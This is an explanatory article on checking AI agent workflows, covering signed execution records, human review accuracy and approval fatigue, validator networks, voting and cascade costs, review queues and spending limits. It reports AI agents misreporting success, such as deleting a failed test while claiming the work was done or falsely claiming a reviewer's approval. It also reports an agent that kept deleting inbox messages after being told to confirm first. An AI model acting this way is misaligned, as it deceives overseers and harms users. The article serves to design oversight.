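*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents and classified 23.5% of failures under verification. Mistaken verification accounted for 9.1% of all failures and missing or incomplete verification for 8.2%, so adding missing checks would have addressed only about a third of the verification failures. Mistaken verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Part of the gap between failed and successful runs arises by definition, since an agent that declares success at the end of a failed run has misjudged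 its work.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists four verification failures in teams whose agents belong to different owners and keep private information. An agent may not recheck a result, may rely on corroboration that nobody checked, may detect a problem that then leads to no action, or may have the evidence but not draw the conclusion. The third resembles the ignored contradictions that Wang and colleagues found in failed runs.

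A verifier can also reject good work. In *Viva La Vida* (2026), which used several agents to search for mathematical proofs, the verifier treated its own technical errors as rejections and required a unanimous vote. Either rule may be sensible alone, but if each of five judges independently fails to return a verdict 5% of the time, the two rules together reject 23% of correct outputs, even if every verdict returned is correct. The verifier's output also contaminated the system's memory, where it could mislead later attempts.

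In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, about 75% of failures were responses that looked plausible but were unusable, with no explicit error.

Blatant misreporting seems much rarer in everyday coding. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the set. Other agents falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work. The 2% excludes honest mistakes, so it isn't comparable with ThinkingBox's failure rates.

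### Signed records of each step

A signed record can expose a false claim of approval. In July 2026, Diagrid announced Catalyst 2.0, a commercial product that keeps such records. According to InfoQ's *Diagrid Catalyst 2.0 Adds Durable and Verifiable Execution for AI Agents*, it works with ten agent frameworks and saves each model call and tool call as a separate step, so a run that fails late can resume without the user paying again for completed calls. The signing comes from Dapr 1.18, the open-source software that Catalyst runs on.

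*What an Unverifiable Agent Chain Costs You in an Audit* (Coyle, 2026) describes three mechanisms. Coyle is an engineer at Diagrid, so this is the vendor's account. First, Dapr keeps a workflow's history as a signed hash chain. It verifies the chain whenever it loads the history and marks the workflow as failed if someone has altered an event. Second, when a program with a different identity performs a step, it signs a statement of its identity, input and output, and the workflow that called it verifies the statement before accepting the result. Third, a workflow can pass its history to the next program with each contributor's part signed separately, so a compromised program in the middle can't rewrite the earlier parts without detection.

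In the bookkeeping example, the ledger service could refuse to post the $360 debt unless the history contained signed entries for the reconciliation and an accountant's approval. The agent's own statement that the accountant had approved would no longer be enough.

According to InfoQ, a signed history proves its own integrity and origin, but not that the agent decided correctly, that a tool returned accurate data or that the history captured every outside effect. Coyle's claim that a remote program "cannot lie about a result" is too strong, because a program can sign a false output too. Of the four claims that people make with the word "verified", a signed history therefore supports execution and part of provenance. It identifies the program that acted, but not the model weights behind it.

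Buying such a product doesn't guarantee signed records either. Dapr leaves signing off by default and can't sign existing history. Turning signing on for a workflow already running causes a verification error. InfoQ also advises users to examine how the software retries tools that can't safely run twice, such as one that posts ledger entries. The announcement named only one early user, the optics manufacturer ZEISS.

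### How much human reviewers catch

A signed approval shows that a person approved a request, but not that they read it. AgentCity sends a step to a person only when its earlier tiers can't settle it, so no later check can catch that person's errors.

An approval rate is a poor measure of a reviewer's quality. If 2% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of them, a reviewer who catches 60% of the bad ones approves 98.8%, and one who approves every request without reading it approves 100%. Measuring the review tier's accuracy requires a set of requests whose right answers are already known.

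Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action. In a second group, a language model reviewed each action. People in the third group set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

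| Permission design | Overreach blocked | Overreach that people approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides on every action | about 60% | 40% |
| A model reviews each action | about 54% | 46% |
| Standing rules | about 40% | 67% |

The standing rules did worst because people rarely used them to decide in advance. They set 114 of 140 rules to "ask", so they still made most decisions when the agent was about to act, and they then approved most of the overreach. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133, and 15 ran automatically.

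Standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people approved a larger share of the overreach. This doesn't fit the common assumption that fewer requests bring closer scrutiny. Perhaps having written a rule made people feel protected, but the three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate a cause.

The 60% isn't a general estimate of what human reviewers catch. An accountant checking invoices has more relevant expertise than the participants did, and some participants may have approved an extra action because they liked it. Bad actions were also far more common than most reviewers would see at work, which may have kept participants alert.

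#### Volume and fatigue

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer's attention is a limited budget. In its thought experiment, one system sends a person five actions a day and another sends 500. The paper suggests that the second is less safe because the tired reviewer approves a dangerous action without reading it. That conclusion depends on how many dangerous actions reach the reviewer and what share the reviewer catches, and the example gives neither number. If ten actions a day are dangerous and the first system sends five of them to a reviewer who catches 95%, the reviewer stops 4.75 a day on average. If the second system sends all ten among its 500, it is less safe only if the reviewer catches fewer than 47.5% of them.

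Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Approval fatigue is the habit of approving without scrutiny after many prompts. Microsoft argued for escalating only actions that are uncertain or have a high impact. Uncertainty alone would be a poor filter, since Kohli's nine judges were sometimes unanimously wrong. The same document cites Google DeepMind work on how attackers might deliberately target reviewers. They might flood a reviewer with requests, or use a harmless-looking summary to exploit automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

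*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had stopped reviewing actions by switching on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt had not given enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Since the sample consists of reported problems, it can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

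*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or deadline pressure rather than growing trust. It suggests that approval prompts should show whether an action can be undone. Amazon's Bedrock Agents also improves on a yes-or-no prompt by letting a person take over a proposed action and change its details before it runs.

This evidence doesn't establish how fast the catch rate falls as people review more agent actions for approval. A company could measure it by mixing altered invoices into the accountant's queue, much as Sarmenta's servers sent volunteers jobs with known answers. Estimating a catch rate near 60% to within ten percentage points takes about 92 planted errors, or 4,600 reviews if one item in 50 is planted. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% on quiet days to 60% on busy days, the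 company would need about 80 planted errors for each type of day.

#### Getting the request to a person

Reviewers can't catch a mistaken action if the agent never submits it for review. In the hotel example, the policy required a manager's approval, but the agent usually went ahead without it. Yan describes a similar incident in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox and didn't stop when told to. Prompt instructions can't enforce an approval step, so software has to hold the tool call until the approval arrives.

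Yan also built a program of this kind, which sits between the agent and its tools. A language model labels each tool's possible consequences based on its description, and the program then applies the user's rules. On 100 tools new to the model, many chosen to be difficult, it agreed with human annotators on the main kind of action 90% of the time and on the full set of action labels 69% of the time. A dangerous tool mislabeled as harmless could bypass the reviewer. The model also doesn't process the details of individual calls, so a rule about spending would treat a $5 payment and a $50,000 payment alike unless another check examined the amount.

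### Public registries and validator networks

When agents belong to strangers, no single company can choose the reviewer for everyone. ERC-8004, a standard proposed for Ethereum in 2025, provides three public registries for this situation: one for agents' identities, one for customer feedback and one for validation. To use the validation registry, an agent's owner or operator submits a request that names a validator and includes a hash of the material to check. The validator replies with a score from 0 to 100 and can attach a link to its evidence.

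The standard leaves the method of validation open so that security can match the value at risk. Customer ratings may be enough for an agent that orders a pizza, while a medical diagnosis might justify re-execution by validators with money at stake, a cryptographic proof or secure hardware. Under EigenAI's formula, with a deposit of $180, cheating on a $20 order loses money on average if the chance of detection exceeds 10%. For a $20,000 payment, the same deposit would require a chance above 99%.

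The registry records a validator's verdict without testing it, and it leaves stakes and slashing to the scheme the validator belongs to. The agent's side chooses the validator, so a dishonest owner can choose an accomplice. Two scores of 100 can mean different things, since one validator may have confirmed which model ran and another may have judged the answer. Anyone who relies on a score therefore needs to know who gave it and what they checked.

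GenLayer is a blockchain network whose own validators act as judges. Its contracts can depend on questions that need judgement, such as whether a delivered report meets a written brief. One validator, the leader, puts the question to a language model and proposes a result. The others, whose operators can choose different models, decide whether the result is acceptable under a rule in the contract. If a majority agrees, the network provisionally accepts the result. During a waiting period, anyone can post a bond and appeal, which brings in a larger group of validators.

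This form of escalation uses more resources only on disputed cases. But as with other leader-based protocols, a mediocre proposal can pass. A larger panel also helps only if its members are usually right. If each validator independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote of 5 is right 68% of the time and a majority vote of 25 is right 85% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the same increase in panel size reduces accuracy from 32% to 15%.

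There appear to be no independent figures on how much agents use ERC-8004's validation registry, how often GenLayer's users appeal, or how often an appeal changes the result. Appeal figures would also be hard to interpret, because a low appeal rate could mean that the first panels decide well, that nobody checks their decisions, or that users don't think an appeal is worth the bond. A reversal shows only that a larger panel disagreed with a smaller one. To find out which panel was right, someone would have to submit disputes with known answers and appeal the results.

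## Cost and delay of tiered checking, worked on one workflow

The bookkeeping workflow from earlier examples has ten nodes when written out step by step. Four nodes run ordinary programs, five run a model, and one waits for an accountant's approval.

| Node | Run by | Starts after | Check in the tiered design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather the files | Program | – | Hash of each copy against the original |
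| Parse the bank file | Program | Gather | Second run, hashes compared |
| Extract invoice amounts | Model | Gather | Two executors, a third if they differ |
| Categorize spending | Model | Extract | Two executors, a third if they differ |
| Match payments to invoices | Model | Extract, parse | Two executors, a third if they differ |
| Balance the accounts | Program | Match | Second run, hashes compared |
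| Explain the differences | Model | Balance | The accountant reads the explanation |
| Approve | Accountant | Explain | – |
| Post to the ledger | Program | Approve | Separate look at the ledger |
| Report to the director | Model | Post, categorize | Program compares its figures with the ledger |

The prices and times here are illustrative. A model run costs 10 cents, takes one minute on average and is right 90% of the time. A program takes two seconds, costs almost nothing and makes no mistakes. The accountant is paid $60 an hour and spends five minutes on each case, but a case takes 20 minutes on average because it waits behind others. The accountant stops 60% of wrong entries, about the share of bad actions that people blocked in Yan's experiment. Errors are independent, and wrong answers to the same task match.

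| Design | Model runs | Cost | Average time | Runs that post a wrong entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks, approval skipped | 5 | $0.50 | 4 min | 19% |
| One run per node, with approval | 5 | $5.50 | 24 min | 7.6% |
| Three executors on every node, three accountants | 15 | $16.50 | 44 min | 1.9% |
| Tiers matched to nodes | 8.5 | $5.85 | 25 min | 2.2% |

A wrong entry results when the extract or match node errs and the accountant misses it. The costs leave out rework after a rejection.

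The tiers cost 35 cents more than one run per node plus approval and prevent about 70% of the wrong entries. The accountant's time makes up $5 of the $5.85. If errors clustered on hard documents, as in the smudged-invoice example, the tiered design would post a wrong entry in about 5.5% of runs.

Putting three executors on every node wastes much of the extra money. A program can't count votes on free text such as the explanations, and posting to the ledger isn't safe to repeat. A majority vote of three accountants would stop 65% of wrong entries, compared with 60% for one accountant, and would add $10. Extra votes may not help even where a program can count them. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote of 12 models on medical questions was 88.0% accurate, compared with 88.3% for the best single model.

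Cost adds up over all ten nodes, but delay depends on the longest chain of nodes that wait for one another. In this workflow, that chain includes every node except parse and categorize. The categorize node has about 22 minutes before the report needs its output, so two extra executors there add 20 cents and almost no delay. Two extra executors on the extract node also add 20 cents, but any time spent waiting for them delays the whole run.

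### When to stop waiting for votes

The delay from a vote depends on how many results the orchestrator waits for. Suppose run times are independent and exponential with mean m, so a run's chance of finishing in the next second doesn't depend on how long it has already taken. With three runs under way, the first result arrives after m/3 on average, the second m/2 later, and the third another m after that. Waiting for two results therefore takes about 0.83m on average, and waiting for all three takes about 1.83m.

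Once two results match, the third can't change the verdict. If each executor errs 10% of the time and wrong answers always match each other, the first two results differ in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases. The orchestrator waits for the third result only then, so the average delay is 0.83m + 0.18m, or 1.01m.

| Rule | Average runs started | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| One executor | 1 | 1.00m |
| Three at once, wait for all | 3 | 1.83m |
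| Three at once, stop when two match | 3 | 1.01m |
| Two at once, a third if they differ | 2.18 | 1.68m |

In the ten-node workflow, starting all three executors at once on the voted nodes would raise the cost from $5.85 to $6.10 and save a little over a minute. Cancelling the unneeded run could recover some of the money, depending on how the provider charges for cancelled calls.

Real run times don't match the formula exactly. Bhardwaj and colleagues timed 31 turns by agents from four providers. The median was 48 seconds, three-quarters finished within 73 seconds, and the slowest took 271 seconds. If the times followed an exponential distribution with the same median, three-quarters would finish within 97 seconds, so most runs varied less than the formula assumes. If every run took exactly m, three results would arrive together, and only the two-then-a-third rule would add delay.

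Larger panels can stop early too. *EMS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls five of nine agents at once, then adds one at a time until the remaining votes can't change the winner. Across five sets of questions, this used 5.84 agents on average and 44% fewer tokens than a full vote, with the same average accuracy of 87.0%. Calling agents one at a time saves money but can add delay on disputed questions.

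### Escalation on disagreement

Running two executors and calling a third only if they differ gives the same verdict as a full 2-of-3 vote. If the first two agree, they already form a majority. If they differ and only two outputs are possible, the third must match one of them. With more possible outputs, all three may differ, in which case a full vote would have no majority either. The expected number of runs is 2 + d, where d is the rate at which the first two disagree.

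The disagreement rate depends on the task. In *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026), two models of different designs disagreed on 14.2% of test examples overall, but on 4.1% for one task and 26.8% for another. Escalating to a third run only when the first two disagree would therefore take an average of 2.14 runs per example overall, 2.04 on the first task and 2.27 on the second.

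ZZ, the server system described earlier, used this idea in 2011. Wood and colleagues ran four web applications on four shared machines. When requests took long enough to process, ZZ handled up to 66% more of them than a system with 3f + 1 working replicas and up to 33% more than one with 2f + 1. When a request took a tenth of a millisecond, the 3f + 1 system was fastest, because agreeing on the order of requests took longer than carrying them out. Model calls are much slower, so agreeing on their order is unlikely to take longer than running them.

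ZZ also starts spare replicas when an expected reply is late. The deadline is K times the first reply's response time, and one example in the paper uses K = 4. That value would be too strict for agents with exponentially distributed run times. The slower of two such agents takes more than K times as long as the faster with probability 2/(K + 1), so K = 4 would start an unneeded third run 40% of the time. A fixed deadline of 3.7m would start one only 5% of the time.

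A low disagreement rate saves money, but it can be a sign that the two agents make the same errors. When they do, they agree, and the error never reaches a third agent. In the smudged-invoice example, the two agents disagree on 13.5% of invoices, compared with 18% if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that highly accurate judge models made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, even when the models came from different providers. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) uses a small set of labelled examples to find judges that add no information to a panel. A company could use such a test to choose its second executor as well as its third.

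### Cheap judges before expensive ones

Low confidence from a single judge can also trigger escalation. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies this to models that judge which of two responses people would prefer. A cheap model judges first, and a stronger one takes over if the first model's confidence is too low. If every model's confidence is too low, the case stays unjudged.

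The method measures the model's confidence by giving it several sets of example judgements, as if from different people, and checking how far its answers agree. It then sets the confidence thresholds using about 500 cases that people have already judged. This guarantees, with 90% probability over the choice of those 500 cases, that agreement with people on the cases the method judges will reach a chosen target.

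On real chatbot conversations, with a target of 80%, the results were:

| Judges | Agreement with people | Cases judged | Cost relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 77.8% | 100% | 1 |
| Cascade ending in GPT-4 | 80.2% | 77.6% | 0.215 |
| Cascade without GPT-4 | 80.3% | 68.3% | 0.126 |

Raising the target to 85% reduced coverage to 60.9% and raised the relative cost to 0.655. These costs exclude handling the unjudged cases. If each went to the accountant at $5, this review would add an average of $1.12 per case to the cascade ending in GPT-4 and $1.59 to the cheaper one. The cheaper cascade would then cost more overall unless a GPT-4 judgement cost more than about $5. People also agreed with one another less on the unjudged cases, so one person's verdict on them would be less certain than usual.

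*CLEV* (2025) applied the two-then-a-third rule to model judges. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested it on decision models, which return a fixed verdict and a probability instead of text. The rule gave the same verdicts as a three-way vote at roughly half the cost. The saving exceeds one-third because the most expensive model runs only when the other two disagree.

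A cascade did better still. It ran the most accurate decision model first and escalated only that model's least confident verdicts. On factual errors, fabrications and statements unsupported by a source, the cascade made 1.1 to 1.3 calls per item and matched or beat the much larger gpt-6-sol at 1% to 3% of the cost. It scored 3.9 percentage points below gpt-6-sol on logical contradictions and 7.1 points below it on broken instructions. In 69% of its errors, gpt-6-sol reported at least 90% confidence, so a rule that escalated only below 90% would miss most of its errors.

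False alarms can cost more than running the judge. At the paper's prices, gpt-6-sol checks a response for errors against its source for about 0.4 cents, but it flagged 28.8% of responses that had none. If every flag went to the accountant, those false alarms would cost an average of $1.44 per sound response. The decision model pplx flagged 3.2% of sound responses but missed 31.5% of the bad ones, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9%.

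Adding more levels rarely helps. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) found that cascades of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best choice of a single model. Using more than two models did not improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. One reason may be that questions with low confidence scores are often hard for every model. In an earlier version of the paper, a small program that chose the model in advance beat the best cascade on four of five datasets, because a cascade always pays for the cheap model first. The bookkeeping workflow could likewise send handwritten invoices straight to a stronger model.

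### The queue for human review

In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random at a steady average rate, review times are exponentially distributed, and one reviewer handles cases in the order they arrive. If the reviewer can handle μ cases an hour and λ arrive, the average time per case, including waiting, is 1/(μ − λ) hours. The accountant needs five minutes per case, so μ is 12.

| Cases arriving per hour | Average time per case |
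|---|---|
| 6 | 10 min |
| 9 | 20 min |
| 11 | 60 min |
| 11.5 | 120 min |

At 12 or more arrivals an hour, the queue in this model grows without limit. Faster agents can't raise the number of completed workflows above 12 an hour, and sending cases to the accountant sooner only lengthens the queue.

Escalations from other nodes share the same queue. At nine workflows an hour, approvals alone produce the 20-minute average. If the company dropped the third executor and sent every split vote to the accountant, three voted nodes with an 18% disagreement rate would add 0.54 cases per workflow. That would bring arrivals to 13.9 an hour, more than the accountant can handle. The 10-cent tiebreaker is therefore worth much more than its effect on accuracy alone. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) similarly places a larger model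 between the first model and the human expert.

Small changes help most when the reviewer is nearly overloaded. At 11 arrivals an hour, cutting review time from five minutes to four would reduce the average from 60 minutes to 15. A clearer explanation of each difference might save that minute, as long as the accountant doesn't check less carefully. A second accountant sharing the queue would reduce the average to about six minutes, but each would be busy less than half the time, so the company would need other work for them.

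The formula underestimates delays in month-end bookkeeping, when cases arrive in bursts. It also assumes that the accountant is always at work, but a case that arrives on Friday evening could wait until Monday.

### Where to put the expensive checks

An early error costs more to fix the later someone finds it. If the accountant discovers a wrong invoice amount, the extract, categorize, match and explain nodes must all run again, followed by another review. This costs $5.40 and takes about 23 minutes.

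A vote on the extract node costs 11.8 cents on average beyond the first run and cuts the node's error rate from 10% to 2.8%. The accountant would have caught 60% of the prevented errors, so the vote saves 0.072 × 0.6 × $5.40, or about 23 cents, in rework. This saving exceeds the cost of the vote even without counting the wrong entries that the accountant would have missed.

Only the report depends on the categorize node, so correcting a wrong category means repeating only two model runs, which costs 20 cents. A vote there is worthwhile only if a wrong category does more than about $1.60 of harm on average. Otherwise one run is enough, perhaps with an occasional duplicate, as in BOINC's adaptive replication.

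The other place for an expensive check is just before an action that is hard to reverse. After the votes, 5.5% of runs reach the accountant with a wrong entry, and the accountant stops 60% of these entries. Each wrong entry stopped therefore costs about $150 in review time. That is too much for an error that can be corrected cheaply later, but reasonable for preventing a large payment that the company couldn't recover. Cryptographic proofs of a model's reply cost many times as much as the model run, so they would make sense only when the stakes are similarly high.

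*Agentic Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) matches checks to risk in a network of agents run by strangers. Low-risk tasks rely on reputation, medium-risk tasks require the agent to pass a small test first, and irreversible actions require attestation and signed tool logs. In a simulated workflow that created and published a poster, with 20% of the agents malicious, about 66% of runs succeeded with checks and 2% without. The unchecked system always chose the top search result, and malicious agents could inflate their own rankings. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of testing agents over trusting their advertisements, but gives little evidence about which tier is best.

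### Spending limits set before a run

Averages don't tell a company the most that one run could cost. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate a limit from settings that an operator can read in advance. If node v may make at most m_v attempts, and the whole graph may go back to repair earlier nodes at most R times, the total number of attempts is at most

(R + 1) × (sum of all m_v).

Suppose each model node may make three attempts, every other node one, and the graph may make one repair. The workflow can then make at most 2 × (15 + 5) = 40 attempts. An attempt at a voted node can take three model runs, so the workflow could use up to 66 model runs and two reviews. At the illustrative prices, this comes to $16.60, compared with the $5.85 average. A firm spending limit also needs a cap on tokens, since one long run can cost far more than 10 cents.

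One repair allowance must cover the whole graph. If each node had its own allowance that reset after every repair, two nodes could send work back to each other forever. More attempts also give a weak check more chances to fail. If a check independently misses 10% of bad outputs, an agent that submits three bad outputs has a 27% chance of getting at least one accepted.

A limit in a settings file may have no effect. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their system checked elapsed time against the limit only between attempts, so one agent with a 120-second limit ran for more than 300 seconds. When they fixed this, they discovered that 65 of their 69 workflows allowed only 60 seconds for ten attempts, too little for most agents to finish even two. They now allow 90 seconds per attempt. For every limit, they suggest asking which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it.

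They also reserve part of the time limit for the agent to write a handover note, which the next run can use if this one is stopped. Another rule stops an agent after a set number of attempts in a row that change nothing. If that number is three and the overall limit is ten attempts, an agent that never makes progress stops seven attempts early, which saves about six minutes at the median turn time.

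None of these limits covers time spent waiting for a person, so the workflow needs a separate rule for an approval that never arrives, such as reassigning the case after a day and cancelling the posting after a week.
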